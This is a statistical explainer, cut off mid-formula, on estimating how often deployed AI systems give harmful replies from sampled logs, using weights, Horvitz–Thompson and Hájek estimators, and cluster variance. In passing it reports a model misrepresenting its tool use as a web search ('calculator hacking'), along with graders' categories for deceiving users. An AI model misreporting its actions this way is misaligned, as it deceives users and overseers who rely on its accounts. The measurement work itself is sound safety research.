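# Estimating how often AI systems produce harmful outputs from sampled deployment logs: survey weights, clustering and multilevel models

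## What is being measured, and how is a deployment log organised?

Companies that run AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants keep logs of users' conversations with these systems. They use the logs to estimate how often a system gives harmful replies and how often people try to misuse it. They are estimating a prevalence, which is the share of replies, conversations or users that have a specified harmful property in a specified period. The largest logs are too big to label in full, so a company draws a sample, labels it, and calculates a rate with a margin of error. The methods come from survey statistics, which developed largely around official statistics on whole populations.

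Sampling is unavoidable because a widely used chatbot has too many conversations to label them all. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. The user count has since reached 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). In one of the largest published measurements of misbehaviour, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI team used an AI model to label about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Even at ten user messages per conversation, that is less than a thousandth of what users sent in one week of July 2025.

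The events are also rare. One misbehaviour the team tracked appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. A random sample of 10,000 replies would contain three or four such cases on average, but could easily contain one or seven by chance.

### From turn to product

The basic unit is the assistant turn, which is one reply by the AI system. Turns make up a conversation. A session is one continuous period of use and may contain several conversations. For example, a student who asks for help with an essay and then opens a new chat about dinner has had one session and two conversations. Each session belongs to a user and takes place in a product, such as a chat app, a coding tool or an API (the interface other companies use to build the model into their own software). In a 2026 analysis of its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people,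 which means that many of the sessions must have come from users with more than one session in the data.

Systems that act as agents add a level below the turn, the tool call. An agent may run code, edit files and search the web to produce one reply, and each of these actions is a tool call. Williams and colleagues note that a typical piece of agentic work can involve hundreds of them.

In real logs, a unit can belong to more than one larger unit, so the levels do not form a strict hierarchy. For example, a conversation spans two sessions if the user returns to it a week later. Users and products are crossed rather than nested, because the same person may use the chat app at home and the coding tool at work.

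The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people. Chatterji and colleagues expected their count of accounts to exceed the number of people somewhat, because one person may have several email logins. For people who use ChatGPT without logging in, the count uses browser cookies, so someone who clears their cookies or switches device within the week counts twice. Counting accounts can also miss people, because a family may share a login, and a business that builds a customer-service bot on an API may serve thousands of people through one account.

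An API log may not even identify sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, although it can follow a piece of work from start to finish in its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic therefore analysed 998,481 API tool calls in isolation. An analyst estimating a rate per user or per session has to state which identifier stands in for the user or session, and some products have no good one.

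### Misuse by users and failure by the model

A harmful property can belong to the user's side of the conversation or the assistant's. Misuse is something a user does, such as asking for malware, and a failure is something wrong with the assistant turn. If the system writes the malware, the log contains both, but if it refuses, the log contains only attempted misuse. Failures also occur without misuse. For example, no user asked for "calculator hacking", the misbehaviour with the rate of 35 per 100,000, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search.

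Williams and colleagues had graders check the final assistant turn of each sampled conversation against 20 categories of failure. Some categories cover disallowed content, such as sexual content, and others cover misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The resulting rates are per assistant turn and depend on the graders' judgments, which may be wrong.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users and messages show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or heavy emotional reliance on the chatbot. These estimates describe what users write, but a person in distress is not misusing the chatbot. For the model's replies, OpenAI reported only relative changes. Replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% rarer for both mental health and suicide, and about 80% rarer for emotional reliance.

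A relative change does not determine a prevalence. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% of the relevant replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The share of all turns that contain a bad reply to a user with signs of psychosis or mania is the share of turns where such signs appear, multiplied by the share of those turns where the reply falls short. If the first share is 0.01% and the second is a hypothetical 7%, the result is 7 per million turns. If the second is instead 0.7%, the result is 0.7 per million. The second share can't be taken from OpenAI's test, in which the new model met the guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations. The company chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

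### How the unit changes the answer

The October figures come in pairs, one per user and one per message.

| Sign in what users write | Users active in a given week | Messages | Same definition in both columns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | Yes |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) | No |
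| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | Yes |

On the same product, the share of users flagged for psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages flagged for them. This is because one flagged message is enough to flag a user for the week, while that user's other messages, such as those about homework or recipes, still count in the denominator of the message rate.

The gap between the two rates can be used to estimate how many flagged messages each flagged user sent. In July 2025 the average user sent about 26 messages a week (18 billion divided by 700 million). If this still held in October, and OpenAI's "messages" are the ones users send, then there were 0.0026 flagged messages per user (0.01% of 26). Dividing by the 0.07% of users who were flagged gives between three and four flagged messages for each of them. The published figures are heavily rounded, so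 anything from about two to five and a half is possible. Even at the top of that range, most of the messages a flagged user with average volume sent that week would not have been flagged.

The per-turn rate can also be higher than the per-user rate. Suppose a log has 100 users and 1,000 turns, and one user accounts for 500 of those turns. If half of that user's turns are harmful and no others are, the prevalence is 25% of turns but 1% of users. A per-turn rate is more sensitive to a few heavy users, while a per-user rate doesn't show how much harm each flagged user encountered.

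The suicide figures cannot be compared in the same way. The user figure, 0.15%, covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure, 0.05%, also covers implicit signs and ideation. The difference comes partly from the unit and partly from the definition, and the published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects. If OpenAI had applied the broader definition to users, the user figure would have been the same or higher. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported that around 1.2 million users a week talk to the chatbot about suicidal ideation. That number is 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, so it uses the narrower definition, planning or intent, but the description is closer to the broader one.

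A rate per user also depends on the length of the period. If 0.07% of a fixed body of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the share over four weeks is 0.07% if they are the same people every week and 0.28% if they are different people every week. But if the message rate is 0.01% every week, it is also 0.01% over the four weeks. Readers can't add the three rows of the table to get a total because, as OpenAI notes, some users and messages fall into more than one category.

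The right unit depends on the question. Users are the unit to count when estimating how many people may need help, while assistant turns are usually better for comparing the reliability of two models. The unit that is easiest to sample may suit neither purpose. For example, Anthropic notes that its sample of tool calls over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence, such as software work with repeated file edits, so it reflects the volume of agent activity rather than the spread of uses.

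### The vocabulary of sampling

Suppose a chat app logged 10 million assistant turns in October. These turns are the *finite population*, the actual set of units in question. A survey defines its population by the type of unit, the place and the reference period, as Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* sets out; here these are assistant turns, the chat app, and October. Write N for the number of turns, and let yᵢ be 1 if turn i is harmful and 0 if it is not. The prevalence is then

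P = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

Every quantity in this formula is fixed, because the turns have already happened and each was either harmful or not. The only randomness comes from the company's choice of which turns to label.

The *sampling frame* is the part of the log that the company can sample from. It is often smaller than the population. Chatterji and colleagues, for instance, could not sample conversations that users had deleted.

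A turn's *inclusion probability* is its chance of entering the sample under the sampling design. In a simple random sample of 10,000 turns out of 10 million, every turn has an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000. The *sampling weight* is one divided by that probability. Here it is 1,000, so each labelled turn represents roughly 1,000 turns in the log.

Inclusion probabilities are often unequal, sometimes unintentionally. For their main sample, Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations uniformly and then took one message from each. A message in a two-message conversation was therefore 25 times as likely to enter the sample as a message in a fifty-message conversation. The team adjusted its weights to match daily message totals, because the table it drew from was itself a sample whose rate had varied over time. This adjustment does not by itself correct for conversation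 length, which requires weighting each sampled message in proportion to the number of messages in its conversation. Correcting for length matters if, for example, harmful replies are more common in long conversations.

A *stratum* is a group of units that the design always samples from. If the company takes 5,000 turns each from the chat app, the coding tool and the API, each product is a stratum, and all three are certain to appear in the sample. A *cluster* is also a group of units, such as all of one user's conversations, but a cluster sample includes only some of the groups. The same groups can be strata in one design and clusters in another. API customers are strata if the company samples from every one of them, but clusters if it picks 50 customers out of 5,000 and looks only at those.

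A *multistage sample* is drawn in steps. The company might draw 1 user in 1,000, then 2 of the 20 conversations that a chosen user had in October, then 1 of the 10 turns in each chosen conversation. A turn's probability of selection is the product of the probabilities at each step, 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000, so its weight is 100,000. For a user with 200 conversations, the middle step would be 1/100 and the weight a million. The unit drawn first, here the user, is the *primary sampling unit*. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* advises planners to check that a suitable frame exists for the units at each stage. An API log without session identifiers doesn't provide a suitable frame for a design that starts by drawing sessions.

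By contrast, Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly from the eligible traffic in one step, without regard to user or conversation. Every sampled turn therefore has the same weight.

### Last month's log or further use

A harmful-output rate can mean the share of turns in a log that were harmful, such as October's, or the share that would be harmful if people kept using the system. The statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished "enumerative" from "analytic" uses of survey data in work published in 1940 and 1953, as the review *Sample survey theory and methods* recounts. An enumerative study describes an existing population, while an analytic study, according to The W. Edwards Deming Institute's *Enumerative and Analytic Studies*, concerns the process that produced the results and will go on producing them. Statisticians often describe the analytic target as a rate in a *superpopulation*,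 an imagined source from which the actual log is one draw.

The margin of error means something different for each target. *Finite-population inference for cross-fitted estimators of treatment contrasts in stratified multistage surveys* (2026) explains the difference using imagined repetitions. For the enumerative target, each repetition draws a new sample from the same population, and the margin of error describes how much the estimate would vary between samples. For the analytic target, each repetition also generates a new population, as if October had happened again with other users asking other things.

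Suppose the company labels all 10 million October turns without a mistake. It then knows October's rate exactly, with no margin of error, but some uncertainty remains about the rate in further use. For a simple random sample of n turns from a log of N, the variance of the estimated rate around the log's own rate P is very nearly (1 − n/N) × P(1 − P)/n. The factor 1 − n/N falls to zero when the sample is the whole log. If turns were independent draws from an unchanging process, the variance around the process's rate would not include that factor. With 10,000 turns out of 10 million, the factor is 0.999, so the two variances are practically equal.

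So for a small sample from a large log, this term gives no practical reason to worry about which target one has in mind. The concern is that the process changes over time. Williams and colleagues compared misbehaviour rates over time and found that they often varied more within a single model's deployment than they changed when a new model replaced it. They caution that updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and other adjustments during deployment complicate the comparison. Even so, a rate measured in one month may be a poor guide to the next, even with the same model in place. The team therefore treats its forecasts as conditional on the traffic it sampled. OpenAI's shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts among the reasons past conversations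 could differ from later ones. A larger sample of October's turns narrows the margin of error around October's rate but does not correct for any of these changes.

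## How do weights turn an unequal sample into a rate for the whole log?

The share of harmful turns in a sample is a fair estimate of the share in the log if every turn had the same chance of selection. Many convenient designs give turns unequal chances, and the sample share can then be far off, no matter how many turns the company labels.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations. Of these, 900 have 2 assistant turns each, and 1% of their turns are harmful. The other 100 have 50 turns each, and 4% of their turns are harmful. The short conversations contain 1,800 turns, 18 of them harmful, and the long ones contain 5,000 turns, 200 of them harmful. Across the whole log, 218 of 6,800 turns are harmful, a prevalence of 3.2%.

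Now suppose the company draws conversations at random and labels one random turn from each. About nine in ten of the labelled turns come from short conversations, so the unweighted rate averages 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%. Labelling one turn from each of the 1,000 conversations would still give about 1.3%. This is the average of each conversation's share of harmful turns, not the share of harmful turns in the whole log.

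To get the rate per turn, the company multiplies each label by the number of turns in its conversation. For a sample of 90 short conversations and 10 long ones, the weighted count of harmful turns is on average 90 × 2 × 1% + 10 × 50 × 4% = 21.8. The weights add up to 90 × 2 + 10 × 50 = 680, so the rate is 21.8 / 680, or about 3.2%.

The unweighted rate is biased here because conversation length affects both selection and harm. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017), a paper on survey experiments, shows that this kind of bias equals the covariance between a unit's outcome and its inclusion probability divided by the mean inclusion probability. In the example the covariance is negative, at −1.9 percentage points, because the turns most likely to be sampled are the least likely to be harmful. If long and short conversations had the same rate of harm, the covariance would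 be zero and the unweighted rate would be right on average.

Household surveys have the same problem when interviewers question one adult per home. In an example from the UN Statistics Division's *Designing Household Survey Samples* (2008), five sampled households contain 3, 1, 3, 5 and 4 adults. Three of the five adults interviewed, or 60%, have at least secondary education. Their households contain 11 of the 16 adults, so weighting each interviewed adult by the number of adults in the household gives an estimate of 68.75%.

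### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The general rule is to divide each sampled outcome by its inclusion probability. According to Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, the idea that units with a lower chance of selection should count for more goes back to work by Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave it the form that now has their names. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of turn i, with yᵢ again 1 for a harmful turn and 0 for any other. The estimated number of harmful turns in the log is

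T̂ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sampled turns.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the design could produce is the true total. To prove it, let Iᵢ be 1 if turn i enters the sample and 0 if it does not, and sum over all N turns in the log:

T̂ = Σ Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

E[T̂] = Σ E[Iᵢ]yᵢ/πᵢ = Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ.

The second line follows because yᵢ and πᵢ are fixed numbers and only Iᵢ is random. The expected value of Iᵢ is the probability that it equals 1, which is πᵢ.

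The proof requires every πᵢ to be above zero, a condition stated in the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*. If the design can never select a turn, no weight can make up for its absence. The company must also know πᵢ for each turn it samples. The selections don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. Drawing fifty turns from one user therefore does not bias the estimate, although it affects the margin of error. The proof also makes no assumptions about which turns are harmful.

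An unbiased estimate is correct on average across all possible samples, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. If the company draws 100 of the 1,000 conversations and one turn from each, a turn in a short conversation has an inclusion probability of 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20, and a turn in a long one has 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/500, so their weights are 20 and 500. On average the sample contains 0.9 harmful turns from short conversations and 0.4 from long ones, and 0.9 × 20 + 0.4 × 500 = 218, the correct total. About two samples in three contain no harmful turn from a long conversation, and these usually give estimates far below 218. A sample with one such turn gives an estimate of at least 500.

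### The Hájek ratio

Dividing T̂ by N, the number of turns in the log, turns the total into a rate. The Hájek estimator, which takes its name from the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

P̂ = (Σ yᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ 1/πᵢ), with both sums over the sampled turns.

The Hájek estimator is the ordinary weighted average, and the sum of the weights estimates N. Zhao describes the estimator as the Horvitz–Thompson rate divided by an estimate of one.

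The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek rates can differ because the weights in a particular sample rarely add up to N. Suppose the 100 sampled conversations include 14 long ones rather than 10. The weights then add up to 86 × 20 + 14 × 500 = 8,720, although the log has only 6,800 turns. For a property that every turn has, such as containing text, the Horvitz–Thompson rate would be 128% and the Hájek rate would be 100%. As *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) points out, a Hájek mean cannot leave the range of the outcomes, so a Hájek estimate of prevalence always lies between 0% and 100%.

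*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives a more extreme case. Ten units all have an outcome of 1. Nine have an inclusion probability of one half, and the tenth has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If four of the nine enter the sample, the Horvitz–Thompson mean is 0.8. If the tenth unit enters as well, the mean rises to about 10,000. The Hájek mean is 1 in both samples.

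The ratio is also easier to calculate. The UN Statistics Division notes that the weights for a rate only have to be proportional to 1/π, since any constant factor cancels. A company that draws conversations uniformly can therefore weight each turn by its conversation's length and ignore the overall sampling fraction. It also does not need N, the number of eligible turns, which it may not know exactly. To estimate the number of harmful turns, it still needs either the full weights or a count of the turns in the log.

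The other usual argument for the ratio is precision. *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025), a guide, cites three situations in which the statisticians Särndal, Swensson and Wretman considered the Hájek estimator usually better: when outcomes vary little around their mean, when the sample size is not fixed in advance, and when the inclusion probabilities are weakly or negatively correlated with the outcomes. The last condition holds in the conversation-length example.

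For rare harms, though, the Hájek estimator is barely more precise than Horvitz–Thompson. In the variance formula that Khan and Ugander derive for independent selection, each unit contributes (1 − π)/π times a squared term, which is y² for Horvitz–Thompson and (y − P)² for Hájek, where P is the true rate. If P is close to zero, subtracting it changes almost nothing. For a yes-or-no outcome, Hájek can therefore lower the variance by at most a fraction 2P. At a rate of 35 per 100,000, like that of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, that is a reduction of at most 0.07%. If the design samples conversations with high risk scores more heavily, harmful turns have small weights, and Horvitz–Thompson may be the more precise of the two.

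Results from other fields can therefore mislead here. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compares the two estimators on financial data where the population total is known, as it often is for a log. In US data with 10% of the records kept, the average error was 10.5 for Horvitz–Thompson and 5.3 for Hájek. But the Horvitz–Thompson intervals were more reliable. In Hong Kong data with 5% kept, they contained the true value 91.5% of the time, against 84.9% for Hájek. Hájek was more accurate because it removed a large source of variation common to the numerator and denominator. With a rare yes-or-no outcome, most of the variation comes from how many harmful turns enter the sample, and the denominator removes little of it.

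The case for using Hájek on harmful outputs thus rests mainly on convenience and on its staying within 0% and 100%. Its cost is a small bias. The numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, as *Causal inference with misspecified network interference structure* (2023) notes. For independent selection, Miratrix and colleagues approximate the bias as

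−Cov(y, w)/n,

where n is the expected sample size and w is the weight, rescaled to average about 1 in the sample. In the conversation-length example, harmful turns tend to have large weights, so the covariance is positive (about 0.041) and the estimate is slightly low. With 100 labelled turns the bias is about 0.04 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is a hundred times smaller. The random error also shrinks as the sample grows, but only with the square root of its size. For 100 turns from a much larger log with the same mix of conversations, the standard error, which measures the typical distance between estimate and truth, would be about 4.6 percentage points. The bias is about a hundredth of that.

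### Weights in multistage samples

The multiplication of probabilities across stages can be written as a general formula. If the company draws a user with probability p, then c of that user's C conversations, then t of the T turns in a chosen conversation, the inclusion probability and weight of a turn are

π = p × c/C × t/T

w = 1/p × C/c × T/t.

The later factors are conditional probabilities. For instance, c/C is the chance of drawing a particular conversation given that its user is in the sample. The company therefore needs C only for the users it has drawn and T only for the conversations it has drawn. It should record both when it samples, because it may not be able to recover the original count if a user later deletes conversations.

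Suppose every conversation has 5 turns, and the company draws 1 user in 1,000, then one conversation per user and one turn per conversation. The turn drawn from a user with 2 conversations has a weight of 1,000 × 2 × 5 = 10,000, while the turn from a user with 200 conversations has a weight of 1,000,000. Without weights, the two turns count equally, and the result is an average over users. If the company corrects for the length of the conversation but not for the number of conversations per user, the rate still gives too much weight to users with few conversations.

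A single turn with a weight of a million can dominate the estimate, so it is often better to give every turn the same inclusion probability. The company can do this by drawing conversations with probability proportional to their length and labeling one random turn from each. In the 1,000-conversation log, a sample of 100 would include a 50-turn conversation with probability 100 × 50/6,800, and then any given turn in it with probability 1/50. Each of its turns would therefore have an inclusion probability of 100/6,800, as would each turn in a 2-turn conversation. The unweighted share then estimates the 3.2% rate directly. In the larger log with the same mix, the standard error with 100 turns would fall from 4.6 percentage points to about 1.8.

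Statisticians call such a sample *self-weighting*. The UN Statistics Division recommends aiming for one, but warns that surveys rarely achieve it at the national level. One reason is that the counts used to plan the sample go out of date. Counts in a log can go out of date too. If a conversation had 50 turns when the company set its probability and 60 when the company drew the turn, the second factor is 1/60 rather than 1/50, so the turn needs 1.2 times its planned weight.

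Duplicates also change the chance of selection. If a unit appears on the frame twice, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its chance of selection under the handbook's rule is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A person with two accounts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, has a chance of almost 2 in 1,000 and should have about half the usual weight in a rate per person. The company can make this correction only if it knows both accounts belong to the same person. No correction is necessary for a rate per account or per turn.

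### Three samples of ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* shows how much depends on these choices, because Chatterji and colleagues drew three samples with three different designs. Their paper measures usage, such as a message's topic and whether it relates to work, rather than harm. Its unit is the user's message, not the assistant turn. But the same designs could be used to study harmful outputs, and the weights would work the same way.

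- The *conversation sample* is the main sample described earlier, with one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations.
- The *volume sample* has 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users, about 12 per user on average. The team sampled conversations in such a way that each user's share of the data is proportional to that user's message volume.
- The *six-message sample* has up to six messages from each user in the same group.

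A made-up population shows what each sample estimates without weights. Suppose 90 light users each have one conversation of 3 messages, and 10 heavy users each have 20 conversations of 15 messages. Some property applies to 2% of the light users' messages and 10% of the heavy users' messages. The rate per message is 9.3%, because heavy users send 3,000 of the 3,270 messages. The average over users, which counts each user's rate equally, is 2.8%.

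| Sample | Unweighted result in the example | Weight for the rate per message | Weight for the average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation sample | 7.5% | Messages in the conversation | Messages in the conversation ÷ user's total messages |
| Volume sample | 9.3% | Equal weights | 1 ÷ user's total messages |
| Six-message sample | 3.5% | User's total messages ÷ messages sampled from the user | 1 ÷ messages sampled from the user |

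With the right weights, all three samples give 9.3% per message and 2.8% per user. Without them, only the volume sample gives either figure. The unweighted six-message sample comes close to the per-user rate but doesn't match it, because a light user has only three messages and so counts half as much as a heavy user.

The table assumes that, in both the volume sample and the six-message sample, all of a given user's messages are equally likely to be drawn. Making each user's share of the sample proportional to their volume balances heavy users against light ones. To balance one user's long and short conversations as well, the long ones must supply proportionally more messages.

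For the volume and six-message samples, the weights in the table give rates only for the group of about 130,000 users. Weights based on the sampling design cannot extend those rates to users outside the group, who had no chance of selection. Chatterji and colleagues had employment data from public sources for a group of that size, and warn that results based on those data may not represent all users.

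Chatterji and colleagues also adjusted the conversation sample to daily message totals because their source table's sampling rate had varied. Suppose 1% of conversations have some property on Monday and 3% on Tuesday, with equal traffic on both days, and the table keeps 1 conversation in 100 on Monday but 1 in 50 on Tuesday. Tuesday then supplies two-thirds of the sample, and the pooled rate is 2.3% instead of 2%. Scaling each day's weights to its message total brings the rate back to 2%.

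Daily volume in these data grew nearly sixfold, from 451 million messages in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025, while the estimated share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Averaging the two dates equally gives 63%, but weighting them by volume gives 70% because the later date has far more messages.

The daily adjustment also partly corrects for conversation length. If conversations are longer on some days than on others, scaling to message totals gives those days the larger weight they need. But it multiplies the weights of all messages sampled on the same day by the same factor, so it can't correct for differences in length within a day. If the 1,000 conversations at the start of this section all took place on one day, the adjustment would multiply every weight by 6.8 and leave the rate at 1.3%. The paper's description of the sample includes the daily adjustment but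 no weight for conversation length. If the team applied none, the published shares overrepresent what people do in short conversations.

An analyst should first weight each message by the length of its conversation, then rescale the weights within each day to match that day's total. Reversing the order would give too much weight to days with long conversations.

None of these weights can recover the share of users who had at least one flagged message, the kind of rate OpenAI published for signs of psychosis or mania. A weight corrects for how often a unit enters the sample. Here the unit is the user, and a few of a user's messages are not enough to tell whether that user was ever flagged. If one of a user's 60 messages is harmful, a random sample of six has only a one in ten chance of including it. To estimate this rate without further assumptions, a company has to sample users, check all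 their messages for the period, and weight each user by one over that user's probability of being sampled.

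## Does clustering by user, session or product break the independence assumption?

The textbook margin of error for a rate uses the standard error √(P(1 − P)/n), which is correct if the n labelled turns are independent draws. Turns in a log hardly look independent, since someone who asks for malware in one turn often asks again in the next, and a bug in a coding tool can affect every session in that tool. This similarity does not bias the weighted rate, because the Horvitz–Thompson proof requires only known, positive inclusion probabilities. It can make the margin of error too narrow, but only for some sampling designs and some targets.

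Part of the confusion is that "independence" can refer to either the sampling or the outcomes. Design-based inference calculates every expectation and variance over the random sampling design, while model-based inference calculates them over a model of the outcomes (Valliant 2025, talk slides). In a design-based calculation, the company's selection of turns may or may not be independent. In a model-based calculation, the outcomes themselves are random and may depend on each other.

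### Where dependence enters the variance

The design-based variance of the estimated number of harmful turns, in the form that Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, give it, is

Var(T̂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢyⱼ / πᵢπⱼ) × Δᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of turns in the log.

For two different turns, Δᵢⱼ = πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ, where πᵢⱼ is the *joint inclusion probability*, the chance that both turns enter the sample. For a turn paired with itself, Δᵢᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ).

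Δᵢⱼ is zero if the company selects the two turns independently, and positive if selecting one makes selecting the other more likely. The product yᵢyⱼ is 1 if both turns are harmful and 0 otherwise. Two different turns therefore add to the variance only if both are harmful and the design tends to select them together.

Suppose a log has 1,000 users with 10 turns each. All the turns from 10 of the users are harmful and the rest of the log is harmless, so the prevalence is 1%. If the company selects each turn independently with probability 1/10, any two different turns are both selected with probability 1/100, so Δᵢⱼ is zero for them. The variance then comes only from the terms that pair each of the 100 harmful turns with itself. Each term adds 0.09/0.01 = 9, so the variance is 900 and the standard error is 30 turns, or 0.3 percentage points.

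Now suppose the company selects each user with probability 1/10 and labels all of that user's turns. Each turn still has an inclusion probability of 1/10, but two turns from the same user now have a joint inclusion probability of 1/10 as well, so their Δᵢⱼ is 0.09. Each of the 10 harmful users has 90 ordered pairs of different turns, and each pair adds 9 to the variance. The variance rises from 900 to 9,000, and the standard error rises to 0.95 percentage points.

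If the 100 harmful turns had come from 100 different users, the standard error would have been 0.3 points under both designs.

### Turns drawn at random from the whole log

When a company draws a simple random sample of turns to estimate the rate of harmful outputs in that same log, it needs no cluster adjustment, however similar each user's turns are. If it samples n of the log's N turns, every pair of turns has the same probability of being sampled together, n(n − 1)/(N(N − 1)), whether or not the two turns share a user.

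This conclusion conflicts with a habit in economics, where researchers often adjust for clustering whenever doing so makes the standard error larger. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, identify two misconceptions behind the habit: that correlation within groups makes adjustment necessary, and that unnecessary adjustment does no harm. Their counterexample is the average of a random sample, used to estimate the population average. Sampling theory justifies the ordinary standard error there even if outcomes are correlated within groups, and the clustered standard error can give an interval that is far too wide.

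They also ran simulations on census data for 2.6 million people, grouped into the 50 US states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. In one, they repeatedly drew a random tenth of the people and assigned an artificial treatment at random, with effects that differed between states. The ordinary standard error was within about 1% of the true one, while the standard error clustered by state was 29 times too large. Nominal 95% intervals computed from the ordinary error contained the true effect in 95% of samples, and those computed from the clustered error contained it in practically all samples. They estimated a treatment effect rather than a prevalence, but the same argument about random sampling applies.

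In the World Bank's *When should you cluster standard errors?*, the economist David McKenzie imagines three referees of a study of wages. The first wants clustering by local labour market, the second by industry and the third by age cohort, and each can point to a plausible correlation. A reviewer of a log study could likewise ask for clustering by user, product or day. None of these requests is justified when the sample is a random sample of turns and the goal is to estimate a rate in that log. In an earlier version of their paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) proposed checking whether the sampling process first chose some of the population's clusters and then sampled only from those.

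You can't tell from a file of labelled turns with user IDs whether the company drew the turns directly or drew the users first. Abadie and colleagues show that deciding whether to adjust for clustered sampling requires information from outside the sample, so the company should store a description of the sampling design with the labels.

Some designs only look like random samples of turns. If a logging system keeps a turn whenever a scrambled version of its user ID falls in a certain range, it keeps all or none of a user's turns, so the company has sampled users rather than turns. Another common shortcut is to take every thousandth turn from a sorted log. Two neighbouring turns can never both be selected this way, so their joint selection probability is zero, but Tillé and Wilhelm's unbiased variance estimator requires every joint probability to be positive. Valliant notes that analysts then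 "pretend it's something else", for example by treating the order of the list as random. This is usually safe if the sorting spreads the sample across users, but not if the log has a regular cycle that matches the sampling interval.

### Users drawn first, with sessions inside them

When the company draws users first, the variance has to come from differences between users. Suppose it draws m of M users at random and then samples turns from each of them. Chauvet (2015), in *Coupling methods for multistage sampling*, gives the variance of the estimated total, which in this notation is

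Var(T̂) = (M²/m) × [(1 − m/M) × S² + V̄].

S² is the variance between users in their true numbers of harmful turns. V̄ is the average variance that comes from labelling only some of a user's turns.

The analyst can estimate the two parts together by estimating each sampled user's number of harmful turns, calculating the variance s² of these estimates, and using M²s²/m. This is too large by M × S² on average because it leaves out the factor 1 − m/M, but the excess is negligible if the company samples a small share of its users.

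For a rate, the analyst first calculates each sampled user's weighted excess of harmful turns over the number expected at the overall rate:

eⱼ = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − P̂), summed over the labelled turns of user j.

The standard error is then √(m/(m − 1) × Σ eⱼ²) / Σ wᵢ.

A sample contains 100 users with 10 labelled turns each, and all turns are weighted equally, with weight 1. One user has four harmful turns, another has two and a third has one, so the estimated rate is 7 in 1,000, or 0.7%. At that rate, the expected number of harmful turns per user is 0.07. The differences between the actual and expected numbers are 3.93, 1.93 and 0.93 for the three users and −0.07 for each of the other 97. Their squares add up to 20.5, so the standard error is √(100/99 × 20.5)/1,000, or 0.46 percentage points. The formula for independent turns would give 0.26 percentage points.

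Sessions within the sampled users need no further adjustment. If a user's harmful turns are concentrated in one session, the estimate for that user depends heavily on whether the company sampled that session, so the estimates vary more between users. The variance between users therefore already includes the effect of sampling sessions, conversations and turns. Sribney explains in *Multiple clustering levels*, a note for users of the statistics program Stata, that the standard survey estimator allows any amount of correlation within the primary sampling units. Methods that model the later stages can be more efficient, but they need more assumptions.

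West, in *Accounting for Multi-stage Sample Designs in Complex Sample Variance Estimation*, checked this on a US survey of 7,356 women. The standard error for the share who had ever been married was 1.26 percentage points, identical to every digit the software printed, whether or not he specified the second stage of sampling. When he set the first-stage sampling fraction to 1%, the full calculation gave a standard error 0.02% smaller.

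Clustering by session instead of user would be a mistake in this design. If each of the ten labelled turns in the example came from a different session, the calculation would again give 0.26 percentage points, because it would ignore that the company drew all ten together.

The cluster is the unit the company sampled, which may be an account rather than a person. If one person has two accounts and the company samples accounts independently, the two are separate clusters for estimating the rate in the log, even if the person behaves identically in both.

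### Products as strata or clusters

Companies have few products, and the products may have very different rates. If the company samples from every one of them, they are strata, and the differences between them add nothing to the sampling error, because no possible sample leaves a product out. In terms of the variance formula, the company selects turns in different products independently, so Δᵢⱼ is zero for any pair from two products. The variance of the overall rate is

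Var(P̂) = Σ Wₕ² × Var(P̂ₕ), summed over the products,

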